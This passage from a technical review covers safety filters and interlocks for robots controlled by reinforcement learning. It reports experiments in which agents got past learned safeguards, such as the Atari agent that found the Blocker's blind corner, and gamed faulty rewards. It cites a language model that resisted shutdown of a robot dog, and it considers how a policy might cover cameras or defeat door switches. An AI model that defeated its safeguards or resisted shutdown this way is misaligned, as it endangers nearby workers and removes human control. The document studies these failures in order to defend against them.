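The most common method is to subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to the squared correction multiplied by a weight w. The penalty for proposing 3.0 metres per second is about 3,000 times the penalty for proposing 0.3. Because the penalty is part of the reward, the policy also learns to avoid situations in which the filter would later have to correct it.

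A per-sample loss adjusts the policy directly, without changing the reward. Whenever the filter corrects an action, the algorithm trains the policy to propose something closer to the corrected action next time. This moves proposals only to the edge of what is safe and does not take later corrections into account.

The third method, which Markgraf and colleagues introduce, trains a separate network, the penalty critic, to predict the total of all future penalties. The policy then learns to keep that total low while earning reward. Unlike the per-sample loss, the penalty critic can move proposals well inside the safe range.

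The comparison covered a pendulum, a drone, a building's energy system and a navigation task. It used the per-sample loss and the penalty critic in a set-up that treats the filter as the last layer of the policy. With an algorithm that always proposes the same action in the same state, both methods improved results on all four tasks. The penalty critic did better on the first three, where safe and good actions mostly coincide, and the per-sample loss did better in navigation, where the shortest route passes close to obstacles. This set-up took 3 to 12 times as much computing time as treating the filter as part of the surroundings. With an algorithm that varies its actions at random, the reward penalty and the penalty critic were equivalent, helping on the first three tasks and slightly reducing performance in navigation.

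These scores measure how well the robot does its task with the filter on. The remedies also differ in whether they reward a robot for defeating its filter. If the arm covers the filter's camera, the filter makes fewer corrections and the penalty shrinks. A reward penalty therefore adds to the gain from covering the camera, and so does a penalty critic, because it predicts future corrections. The per-sample loss should not have this effect, because it changes only the proposal that the filter has just corrected and gives no credit to an earlier action that prevented a correction. Markgraf and colleagues did not test this, because their robots could not interfere with the filter.

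Developers could avoid the problem by calculating the penalty from the simulator's true state instead of the filter's output. Covering the camera would then not reduce the penalty. The true state is not available in a real cell, but for a speed limit, developers could use an independent speed sensor instead.

### A model or a threshold

A filter has to predict what the robot will do next to decide whether an action is safe, so it needs a model of the robot's weight, motors and brakes, and usually of its surroundings. A hardware interlock only has to check a fixed condition, such as whether a door is closed. The integrator also uses a model, for instance to calculate how far from the arm the protective field should begin, but only once, before the cell goes into service, and can then measure whether the arm stops in time.

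*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a filter depends on an accurate model of the robot. The researchers added a barrier-function filter to a trained walking policy on a Unitree H1 humanoid. The manufacturer's model misstated the robot's weight by more than 8 kilograms, over 10% of the total, and they could only partly correct it. In simulation, the filter eliminated all violations of the limits on the joints. On the real robot, it reduced them from 10 per second to 0.8, and the remaining violations were all of speed limits.

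Their analysis explains why some violations remain. If unmodelled forces change a joint's acceleration by at most δ, the joint's speed can exceed its limit by up to δ/λ, where λ is a constant that sets how sharply the filter reacts near the limit. With δ at 2 radians per second squared and λ at 20 per second, the excess is at most 0.1 radians per second. An integrator could therefore set the filter's limit lower by that amount, but would first have to establish how large δ can get.

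A filter can also have no permitted action to choose. On rough simulated ground, the limits on the humanoid's joints sometimes conflicted, and no action satisfied all of them. Muraccioli and colleagues tried either damping the robot's movements or temporarily returning control to the learned policy with only its motor torques limited. Neither response significantly changed how long the robot kept going. But the second would be risky for a policy that trains with the filter on, because the policy could learn to cause such conflicts to regain control. The policy in these tests could not learn this because its training was already over.

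An interlock does not have this problem, because cutting the power is always possible. Doing so is usually safe for a bolted-down arm with spring-loaded brakes. But a walking humanoid may fall on someone when its motors lose power, so a filter that keeps it balanced could be safer than an interlock that shuts it down.

The two can also work together. In another test, Muraccioli and colleagues started a robot arm from a posture that its policy had not trained with. Without the filter, the arm exceeded a joint limit and triggered the robot's own safety shutdown. With the filter, it stayed within the limit and kept running. By preventing such stops, a filter also reduces what a policy could gain by defeating the interlock. It would not prevent the stops in the example cell that occur when a worker opens the door.

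A filter has the clearest advantage in handling the steel bar, which the door switch and the scanner cannot detect. A filter with the bar in its model can slow the arm before the bar reaches the trolley opening, but it needs to know the bar's length. If the task controller supplies that length, an error there or a policy that has learned to report a shorter bar would make the filter allow the swing. A light curtain at the bin could measure each bar as the arm lifts it out and send the length straight to the filter.

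## Experiments in simulation and on physical robots

Researchers have observed learning agents both defeating safeguards and coming to depend on them, mostly in simulation. Dependence is easier to measure because an experimenter can switch the safeguard off and count what goes wrong. To study defeat, the experimenter has to wait for the agent to find a way around the safeguard, which can take a very long time.

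### A game agent that got past its blocker

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether an agent could learn to play Atari video games without causing any outcome the researchers declared catastrophic. For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched the game in slow motion, blocked each catastrophic move and substituted a safe one. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over the job. The agent lost points whenever it tried a forbidden move.

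The agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen in Pong and avoid shooting its own barriers in Space Invaders. The Blocker prevented every violation in both games. In Pong, it even stopped an agent that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner, a game in which the player runs away from a coyote, was harder. The researchers counted any death on the first level as a catastrophe. Some of these deaths raised the agent's score, because dying at the right moment let it repeat part of the first level, where it scored more than on the unfamiliar second level. The Blocker kept deaths rare for about 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no safeguard. Saunders and colleagues presume that the Blocker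 misclassified this position because it looked so different from the others.

The agent had reached the hazard without altering or triggering the Blocker, as the arm in the example cell does when it swings a steel bar through the trolley opening. The agent lost points for a death attempt that the Blocker detected but could gain points from one that it missed, so training favoured the attempts that the Blocker missed.

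The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, then retrained it. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which still meant about one death every 10,000 frames. The rate for an agent with no safeguard was 50 times as high, at 0.005.

If the researchers had stopped after 15 million frames, they would have missed the defeat and had good reason to believe that the first version of the Blocker worked. The 20,000 labelled frames were only about one in 800 of those the agent had gone through when it found the corner.

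Labelling more frames helps, but the cost rises as the agent becomes safer. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person needs as

time per observation × observations per catastrophic one × catastrophic examples needed.

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took about 4.4 hours, at 0.8 seconds per observation and one attempt every 166 observations. An agent that already avoids most catastrophes might attempt one only every 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would then take 110 days.

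These results apply more to a camera system that has to recognise people in any posture and lighting than to a door switch, which checks a single physical condition.

### Exploits by simulated robots

Stories about robots that exploit a flaw in their reward are common, but some are hard to trace to a particular robot. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing its task, but it identifies no robot or laboratory, so the example is only an anecdote. The book also refers to a catalogue of dozens of real cases from robotics and simulation. The catalogue is evidence that such exploits happen, but not of how often, because it leaves out the training runs in which nothing went wrong.

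*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports experiments on three simulated robots in which the researchers deliberately rewarded an exploit. One robot is an arm that has to reach a target. If the arm stays in a certain region of its workspace, its reward is corrupted, as though it were holding down a button there. Random movements rarely keep the arm there long enough, so it typically discovers the exploit only when the target lies inside the region and doing the task properly takes it there.

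This finding matters for the layout of a real cell. If the arm in the example cell sets magnetic part holders down on a shelf beside the door frame, its normal work brings it close to the door switch thousands of times, and it is much more likely to discover that a magnet can defeat the switch. Moving the shelf to the other side of the cell is easy and makes that discovery less likely.

The other two robots are simulated runners with faulty sensors. In one, modelled on real failures of motion sensors in legged robots, a hard impact at speed adds ten times the contact force to the reward. The fault begins at a force of 400, so one hard step is worth at least 4,000 points. In the other, a robot that runs fast with the front of its body close to the ground gains a point for every millimetre below a reference height. Set-ups like these help researchers test remedies and study how exploits develop.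 They don't show how often real robots have such flaws, because the researchers built the flaws in.

Developers can look for exploits by scoring a policy with a measure that was not used to train it. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of software that checks whether a robot has done its task, proposes scoring the same runs twice at regular points during training, once with the checker used to train the policy and once with a panel of checkers the policy has never encountered. A policy that has really improved does well on both.

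In the example cell, the training score could be parts placed per hour, and the independent measure could come from a second door sensor that the training software never reads. If output rises from 300 to 360 parts while that sensor still counts five openings an hour, the arm must be running with the door open. Without a common test of this kind, each team reports how well its own reward model resists exploits, so the claims are hard to compare.

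A general-purpose model may resist being stopped without this kind of trial and error. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot dog resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. The button in that test shut the robot down at its next action, whereas opening the door in the example cell cuts power to the motors regardless of what the task controller does.

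### Switching the safeguard off after training

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested in simulation whether agents trained with a safety filter come to depend on it. They trained 880 agents on three tasks, using two learning algorithms and up to four types of filter, and repeated each combination with ten random seeds. They then ran each trained policy 100 times, with the filter on and with it off.

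In two of the tasks, a small spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from another and has to come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft gets closer, from about 0.5 metres per second at 150 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres, so the policy has to do the last of the braking itself. The remaining task is to keep a pendulum upright.

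The table shows results for PPO with a filter that hands control to a backup controller when necessary. Some agents lost a few points each time the filter intervened.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
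| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two-dimensional docking, many of the unpenalised agents depended on the filter. Removing it lowered the unpenalised agents' success rate by 58 percentage points. The penalty reduced that drop to 27 points, but partly because the penalised agents did worse with the filter on. In three dimensions, the penalised agents did equally well with and without the filter. The unpenalised agents succeeded about half the time either way, which suggests that they had learned the task poorly.

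The pendulum agents probably had no reason to rely on the filter, because their reward was highest when the pendulum was upright, far from the safety limit. The docking agents earned points for getting closer, which gave them a reason to approach faster than the filter allowed. If this explanation is right, agents are most likely to depend on a filter when the reward conflicts with the safety limit, as it does when a robot arm earns more by moving faster near people.

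The penalty was 0.001 points for each step on which the filter intervened. A run lasted at most 1,000 steps, so constant intervention could subtract about one point, the same as the reward for a successful docking. Hamilton and colleagues did not test other penalties, and a larger one might have reduced dependence on the filter further or made learning harder.

They also tried training agents on the action the filter carried out instead of the one the policy proposed. These agents also performed worse when the filter was off. The most consistently successful agents trained without a filter and lost points for breaking a safety limit. They performed well with the filter on or off, but they had to break the limits to learn them, which is acceptable in a simulator but dangerous in a cell with people nearby.

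Dependence was more common with PPO than with the other algorithm, which reuses stored experience. Among the filters, the best results came from one that switched to a backup controller only when the agent was about to leave a precalculated safe set. Filters that corrected each action as little as possible produced early successes, but the agents needed more training to reach high scores. Hamilton and colleagues think agents learn from a wider range of situations when the filter waits until the last moment.

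### Why the random seed matters

A random seed is a number that determines the chance events in a training run, such as the network's initial weights and the random variation in its actions. Changing the seed doesn't change the task, the algorithm or the filter. Hamilton and colleagues found that some agents became dependent on the filter while others, trained with identical settings but different seeds, did not.

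Small differences early in training could explain this. Suppose one docking agent happens to approach slowly at first, so the filter rarely intervenes and the agent learns to brake by itself. Another approaches fast, and the filter brakes for it every time. Both dock successfully, so unless the reward penalizes interventions, it does little to change the fast agent's behavior.

The average success rates do not show how many agents became dependent. A rate of 34% could mean that three or four agents in ten always docked and the rest never did, or that every agent docked about a third of the time. The standard deviation of 0.47 that Hamilton and colleagues report for this result does not distinguish between these cases, because any set of results with 34% successes has a standard deviation of √(0.34 × 0.66) = 0.47. The standard deviation of the scores is more informative. It rose from 0.39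 with the filter on to 15.39 with it off, which would fit a mixture of good agents and very bad ones.

Testing one policy does not establish that the training method is safe. If four in ten training runs produce a dependent policy, a company that trains and tests a single policy has a 60% chance of finding no dependence. If it later retrains with a new seed, the risk of a dependent policy is again 40%. Even ten passes in a row would not establish that the method is safe, because a method that produces a dependent policy one time in ten would still yield ten passes 35% of the time. The company therefore has to test every policy it installs.

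When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier studies, they found that some had given easier starting positions only to the agents with safeguards, or had tuned the settings only for those agents. Once they corrected for such differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

Continued learning can also bring dangerous behaviour back. In the Pong test by Saunders and colleagues, the agent still attempted a forbidden move in about one game in 80 after it had mastered the game, and only the Blocker prevented the consequences. The rate fell to about one in 330 when the researchers froze the policy, and the attempts stopped when they also made it always choose its most probable action. While the agent kept learning, the probability it gave to a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 30%. Neural networks can lose an ability they no longer practise, and an agent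 that rarely approaches danger gets little practice at avoiding it. A robot that goes on learning after installation therefore needs a safeguard even if it passed an earlier test without one.

### Training with a filter and then removing it

Some developers want to use a filter only during training, because it takes computing power and can make mistakes when the robot's sensors are noisy. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) filtered a policy's actions during training and penalized the policy for proposing unsafe ones, hoping it would learn to respect the limits without the filter.

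The first test used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table shows how often different policies succeeded in 1,000 random layouts.

| Safeguards during training | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

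When the filter was removed, the policy trained only with the filter did worse than one trained with no safeguard. This is the expected effect of action aliasing when nothing penalises the policy for proposing unsafe actions.

Adding the penalty solved most of the problem, but removing the filter after training with both still raised the failure rate about sevenfold, from 1.0% to 7.3%. The policy trained with only the penalty and run without a filter did almost as well as the combined method, and the difference of 0.8 percentage points could easily be chance. The gap grew when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's movement, with success rates of 91.7% for the combined method and 87.6% for the penalty alone. The filter's clearest benefit came during training, when it prevented collisions and helped the policy learn faster. The published success rates don't include the spread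 across random seeds, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

Yang and colleagues also trained policies in simulation for a Unitree G1 humanoid and ran them on the real robot without a filter. The robot located obstacles with a camera and steered around them even when following its speed command would have caused a collision. It also climbed stairs without seeing them, relying on sensors in its body. During training for this task, the filter and the penalty had discouraged it from swinging a foot into the next step. The robot climbed steps 30 centimetres high, but when it ran a policy trained without the method, it caught its feet on them and stumbled.

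These demonstrations are encouraging, but Yang and colleagues do not give the number of hardware trials, so readers cannot estimate a failure rate. They also did not compare the real robot's behaviour with the filter on and off. The evidence that a policy can manage without its filter therefore comes mainly from the much simpler navigation task.

### Keeping the filter in use

Wu and colleagues trained their robots with a filter and kept it on after training. In their touchdown game, two four-legged Unitree Go2 robots start at opposite ends of a field 5.2 metres long and 3 metres wide, and each tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

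In simulation, they compared their approach with four standard methods of safe training, each with and without a filter added afterwards. Each approach played 31,200 games. The policies trained with the filter won 76.5% of their games and committed no safety violation in 90.0%, while the next best method won 56.0%. The theorem assumes a perfect filter, but the one used here was a learned approximation, which may explain the violations in the other 10% of games.

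Adding the filter after training usually made the other policies safer in this game, but hardly better at winning. One method's share of safe games rose from 69.1% to 91.5%, while its win rate rose only from 37.2% to 44.6%. In a second version, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter after training cut one method's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0% without improving its safety. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the filter keep proposing unsafe actions, so the filter constantly interrupts them. An integrator who adds a filter to another company's policy could see a similar drop in output, which would give the factory's staff a reason to switch the filter off.

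Wu and colleagues then had a real robot play against a person, with ten trials in each role. The robot reached the line in seven attacks and kept the person from scoring in seven defences. It avoided safety violations in eight attacks and nine defences. The best of the other methods succeeded in five attacks and six defences, and avoided violations in six attacks and eight defences. Ten trials are too few to separate these methods reliably. For example, a result of eight safe attacks out of ten is consistent with a true rate from about 44% to 97%.

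One of the other methods had a perfect safety record in defence, but that means little because the robot moved across the field without challenging the person, who scored every time.

The person and the robot both carried tracking devices during these trials. People who walk into a factory cell usually don't, so a filter there would have to find them with cameras or scanners, which is harder. Wu and colleagues kept the filter on whenever they tested the policies trained with it, so the results don't show how much those policies depend on it.

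Zhang and colleagues also kept the filter on. Their humanoid stayed out of an area reserved for people in 99.95% of 4,096 simulated walks, entering it in about two. A policy without a filter entered it in almost 20% of walks. The filtered robot earned 97% of the unfiltered policy's reward. A simpler, hand-designed filter achieved the same safety rate with 90% of the reward, so the learned filter mainly improved performance. The researchers trained the unfiltered policy separately, so the comparison does not measure what would happen if somebody removed the filter from the filtered robot.

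Zhang and colleagues also froze a finished filter and trained new policies through it on two simple tasks. The new policies performed about as well as the original ones. A company that retrains its robots often could therefore test one filter thoroughly and keep it while the policies change, though each new policy could still become dependent on the filter.

On a real G1, the researchers placed boxes where a person might stand and pushed the robot. It regained its balance after a light push and stayed clear of the boxes, and it fell away from them after a strong push. These demonstrations did not include safety statistics.

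### Letting a recovery controller take over

A filter usually changes one action at a time, but the safeguard in *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) takes over for longer. When a simulated legged robot tilts or sinks too far, a recovery controller brings it back towards an upright position, and the learning policy then resumes control.

As in the drone experiment by Conrad and colleagues, the learning algorithm does not credit the policy with another controller's actions. It also trains the policy to imitate the recovery controller, but only when the recovery succeeded. The policy earns no task reward during a recovery, so training favors behavior that does not make one necessary.

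The researchers trained three simulated robots with ten seeds each and counted falls during training. The recovery controller had to be trained first, and the last column includes the falls from that training.

| Simulated robot | Falls with ordinary PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction including recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a flat running model | 3,899 | 15 | 255-fold | 21.3-fold |
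| Ant, a four-legged model | 37,600 | 866 | 43-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Unitree Go1, a robot dog | 17,458 | 830 | 21-fold | 2.8-fold |

The last column is the fairer comparison for a company that trains one policy. A company that reuses the recovery controller for many policies trains that controller only once, so the reduction approaches the larger figure as the number of policies grows.

Daneshmand and colleagues also tested the finished policies with recovery switched off. The Ant robot's policy worked largely without it, falling 90 times on average during the evaluation, compared with 939 for a policy trained by ordinary PPO, and earning about ten times as much reward. The Go1 robot earned less reward without recovery than with it, and its recovery controller was still active in about 5% of steps after 16 million steps of training. Because the same method left the Go1 more dependent on recovery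 than the Ant, a good result on one robot is weak evidence about another.

The Ant result is striking because that robot had the least reliable recovery controller, which completed only 70% to 91% of its recoveries, compared with 97% to 100% for the other two robots. The method appears to have worked because it imitates only the successful recoveries. Versions without this rule reached the target score on at most two of the ten seeds, while the full method reached it on all ten.

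An unreliable safeguard can also make training more dangerous. Daneshmand and colleagues adapted two earlier methods to use the same recovery controller. These methods led to about 52,000 and 55,000 falls on Ant, more than ordinary PPO with no safeguard. Falls roughly tripled on another simulated robot with even weaker recovery controllers. The researchers recommend measuring how often a recovery controller succeeds before using it in training.

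### What a quiet safeguard means

Counting a safety filter's interventions is an easy first check of whether a robot depends on it. If the filter never intervened during a test, the robot would have behaved the same way without it. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-rotor drone to choose both its next command and how long to wait before the one after. The drone lost 100 points each time the safeguard intervened. After training, it flew without triggering the safeguard.

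That result holds only under the test conditions. When the researchers varied the weight of their simulated machines by up to 30% or added disturbances, the safeguard had to make up for what the policies could not handle. On three simpler machines, removing the safeguard also made control less steady, and the policies had to issue commands 1.27 to 1.84 times as often.

The large penalty did not work with every algorithm. On a simulated pendulum, PPO either fell back to issuing commands as fast as possible or kept running into the safeguard. Haroon and colleagues think the algorithm had trouble learning from penalties that were large but rare. Developers train many robots with PPO, so they can't assume a larger penalty will always stop a robot from relying on its safeguard.

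In a real cell, it is even harder to tell why a safeguard rarely intervenes. If the scanner in the example cell stops the arm less often each month, the policy may have learned to slow down for people, fewer people may be using the trolley opening, or the arm may have knocked the scanner out of position. To find out, a technician can first push a dummy into the protective field and check that the scanner stops the arm. Then, with everyone outside the cell and the scanner switched off, the technician can move the dummy towards the opening by remote control and see whether the arm slows down by itself.

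## When the safeguard itself depends on learning

The door switch, scanner and contactors in the example cell don't use machine learning, so an integrator can keep them separate from the arm's controller. This is harder with a walking robot, which falls when a safeguard cuts its power and may need its learned balance control to stop safely. It is also harder when a neural network is used to detect whether a person is near, because a learned safeguard can make mistakes even when nothing is broken.

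### Falling when the power goes off

ISO's draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include two-legged and four-legged robots and machines that balance on wheels.

Suppose a humanoid is 1.7 metres tall and weighs 70 kilograms. If it topples stiffly, like a uniform pole of length L, its top reaches the floor at

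v = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) = 7.1 metres per second.

This speed is 28 times the reduced speed at which an industrial arm may move while technicians work near it. The fall releases mgL/2, or 584 joules, which is the energy the robot would have if it ran into someone at 4.1 metres per second. A real robot will often buckle at the knees and fall less hard, but limiting its motors would not make the fall gentler, because gravity supplies the energy.

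The American company Agility Robotics had this problem with its humanoid Digit, which moves bins and parts in warehouses and factories. The company's *Built for the Real World* explains that an early version took its safety signals from a controller outside the robot, and that Digit fell if it lost communication with that controller. In the example cell, a cut cable stops the arm and the brakes hold it in place, but applying the same principle to Digit made a lost signal a new hazard.

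Agility then put a safety controller inside the robot and added a category 1 stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered until the machine has come to a controlled stop, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on even after the machine has stopped. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that Digit's power stays on until the robot can stop without falling over. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reports that the safety controller's functions meet performance level (PL) d. That rating does not cover a balance controller that runs on another computer.

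### Sitting down or standing still

A walking robot has three plausible safe states, and they make very different demands on the controller.

| Safe state | What the controller must do | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Power off at once | Nothing | The robot falls on someone |
| Controlled sit-down, then power off | Keep its balance for a few seconds, possibly with a load | The robot falls on the way down, or the person arrives too soon |
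| Standing still with power on | Keep its balance for as long as the person stays | The robot falls or takes a sudden step |

Agility's newest model, Digit 5, detects nearby people and can respond by stopping or sitting, as Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports.

If the robot takes three seconds to sit down, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 4.8 metres in that time. The robot could fall on anyone within 1.7 metres, so it has to start sitting when the person is still 6.5 metres away, even if it was already standing still and reacts instantly. In a busy warehouse, people would come that close so often that the robot would spend much of the day sitting.

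This can work without giving the learned controller authority over the power. The safety controller can request a sit-down, wait three seconds and then cut the power whatever the robot is doing. The learned controller influences how the robot reaches the floor but cannot postpone the cut, so the robot falls if it has not finished sitting when the power goes off.

Stopping safely is harder when the reason for the stop is that the balance controller has failed. Engineers could write a separate sit-down program and run it on another computer with its own motion sensors. That program would have to work from every posture the policy can put the robot in, including mid-stride while carrying a full bin. A backup-based safety filter could help by allowing only steps from which the sit-down program would still work, but the robot might then have to walk more slowly or take shorter steps.

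Standing still interrupts the work least, but it makes the robot's balance a safety function. Claims Journal reports that Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation. Even if none had fallen in that time, we could be 95% confident only that the rate of falls was below 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 46 times the upper limit for PL d. Treating standing as equivalent to a PL d stop would require far more operating time or a different kind of evidence.

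Switching off only part of the robot is a compromise. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, a humanoid developer describes a robot that recognises a person and powers off parts of itself. If the arms lose power while the legs keep balancing, the robot won't drive a gripper into anyone. However, the limp arms may drop their load, and the sudden shift in weight makes balancing harder.

### Approved exit states

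The right way to stop also depends on what the robot is doing. If Digit has pushed a bin halfway onto a shelf, sitting down at once could pull the bin onto somebody. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, proposes that automation teams define and approve an exit state in advance for actions a robot may have to abandon. For the bin, that might mean pushing it fully onto the shelf, stepping back and then sitting down.

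The proposal concerns what happens when someone withdraws a robot's authorisation to act, which can occur without a fault or a hazard. Existing schemes such as PackML, a standard set of operating states for packaging machines, may already define suitable exits, but Gill-Lakhowal advises checking that they cover every case. Teams should also document who approved each exit and how quickly a withdrawal reaches the motors.

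Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing the exits by withdrawing authorisation at random moments and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. If the sit-down fails during 5% of the work cycle, 60 random tests have a 95% chance of revealing the fault. If it fails during 0.1% of the cycle, the same chance requires about 3,000 tests. The team has to repeat the tests every time it retrains a learned controller.

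An exit that lets the robot finish its action also keeps the learned controller in control for longer. If the time allowed depends on the learned controller's report that the bin is still unstable, the policy could learn to keep the bin unstable because each stop reduces its output. A fixed deadline set by the safety controller would prevent this, but the bin would sometimes fall.

### Draft standards for walking robots

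None of the standards written for these robots was ready in the autumn of 2026. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), an automated summary of a guide prepared for the French trade magazine Robot Magazine, reports that none of five relevant ISO texts had been published when the guide was written. It says ISO 25785-1, the draft on robots that need active balance, is the most likely to cover a humanoid walking in a factory.

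In June 2026, ISO listed that draft at the committee stage, where national standards bodies comment on the text before a wider vote and final approval. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a company in the working group, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. If the group keeps to it, the standard will appear in mid-2028, about a year and a half after the EU Machinery Regulation starts to apply. Work on a European version began in January 2026, according to the German standards body DIN.

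The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It covers the robot itself, and a planned second part will cover the integrator's work. Novanta says the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them. The finished standard might therefore require a robot to stop without falling on anyone but leave open whether a learned controller may carry out the stop.

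ISO has a related working draft for other industrial mobile robots, which explicitly excludes self-balancing ones. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which is meant to collect rules common to industrial and service robots, was also a working draft. The revision of the service-robot standard ISO 13482 is further along. Its public enquiry has closed, according to CEN's *Robotics* (2024), and it is in the final approval stage, according to Le Fil Robotique.

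Until these texts appear, manufacturers have to base their safety arguments on general standards. Agility has so far kept every deployed Digit robot behind physical barriers. The barriers protect people from a falling robot as well as from its arms, and they need no learned component.

### A learned safeguard that can switch off another

If a learned perception system can only add stops, its mistakes reduce output but leave the other safeguards in place. Failing to detect a person can be fatal when the system is able to permit motion that another safeguard would prevent.

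A system from the chip company NVIDIA gives a network the more dangerous of these roles. Autonomous forklifts crawl or stop inside truck trailers because their onboard sensors mistake the cargo and walls for obstacles. In NVIDIA's design, a network tracks people and vehicles using cameras around the loading area. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the network finds nobody in the loading area, NVIDIA's system mutes the forklift's onboard safety system, then reactivates it when a worker enters the area.

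A separate monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike those the network trained on. If steam obscures a camera, the monitor raises an alert and the forklift's own safeguards come back on. A part of the chip isolated from the main AI computer makes the final decision. The certification company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept.

The monitor helps with conditions that look unusual, but a worker half hidden behind ordinary boxes might not look unusual, and the network could miss the worker without triggering an alert. The system also discards old events and passes on only those that reach a high confidence threshold. A high threshold is sensible for a message that the area is clear, but for a message that somebody may have entered, it would suppress the uncertain sightings that should restore the safeguard. NVIDIA lets integrators customise this filtering,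 so the risk depends largely on how they set it.

If a learned policy drives the forklift and receives more reward when the onboard safeguards are off, training could favour parking a pallet where it hides part of the loading area from a camera. An integrator can prevent this with a door or light curtain that detects entry into the loading area and restores the safeguards regardless of the network's output.

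Digit 5 will use NVIDIA hardware on the robot itself to detect people. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes how Agility has also added equipment from FORT Robotics, including a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot. The pendant works even if the detection network misses someone, provided the supervisor sees the danger in time. Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027, so its records cannot yet show how reliable these layers are.

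### Why a failure rate describes a network poorly

Unlike a door switch, which fails when a part breaks or sticks, a neural network can miss a person while every component works as designed. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains that car engineers met this problem when they revised ISO 26262, their main functional safety standard. Equipment with limitations could violate a safety goal without any failure, so they developed a complementary standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", which covers foreseeable misuse and situations that a system misunderstands. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) adds that developers build learned components knowing that these components have an error rate and will periodically fail.

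Turning that error rate into a performance level is difficult. Suppose a network misses one person in 10,000 and the robot meets five people an hour. The network then misses 5 × 10⁻⁴ people per hour, 500 times the upper limit for PL d. To reach PL d, it could miss no more than one person in five million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 15 million independent encounters without a miss.

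Counting camera images instead of encounters makes the evidence look much better than it is. If the network misses a person in 1% of images, and the misses are independent, it will miss the same person in ten consecutive images only once in 10²⁰ encounters. But a worker crouching in grey overalls beside a grey machine looks almost the same in all ten. If the network misses the first image, it will probably miss the rest, so the chance of missing the worker in all ten could be close to 1%. A second network trained on similar pictures may fail on the same worker.

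The error rate depends as much on the workplace as on the network. It changes with the lighting, people's clothes and the routes they take. A learned policy can change it too, as when the Atari agent found the one corner where its learned blocker failed.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) lists five ways to fit learned components into existing standards. Developers can estimate the rate of dangerous failures, run redundant learned components, assess the development process, rely on a record of safe use, or add a safety monitoring mechanism. According to the paper, only the monitoring mechanism assures the safety of the whole system. The other four methods support confidence in the learned component.

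### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

ISO and IEC addressed this in a technical report, TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024). The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and check Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II requires additional methods, and no known set of methods is sufficient for Class III.

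The report also grades how closely the technology is involved in safety. At level A, the technology runs inside a safety-related system, and at level B, engineers use it only to develop one. At level C, it has no safety function but can indirectly affect one, and at level D, separation prevents any effect. A network that detects people and stops a robot belongs at level A. The learned arm in the example cell is better described as level C than level D if it can put a magnet beside the door switch, even though its computer cannot write to the safety controller.

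For technology that cannot meet existing standards directly, the report divides the work into three stages: acquiring data, deriving a model from data and human knowledge, and producing outputs. Developers set acceptance criteria for each stage. For a person detector, they might require pictures of people crouching and carrying boxes, check that the trained model handles unfamiliar lighting, and measure how late a detection may arrive. These checks catch gaps that a single accuracy figure would hide, but developers still have to anticipate situations such as a person crouching.

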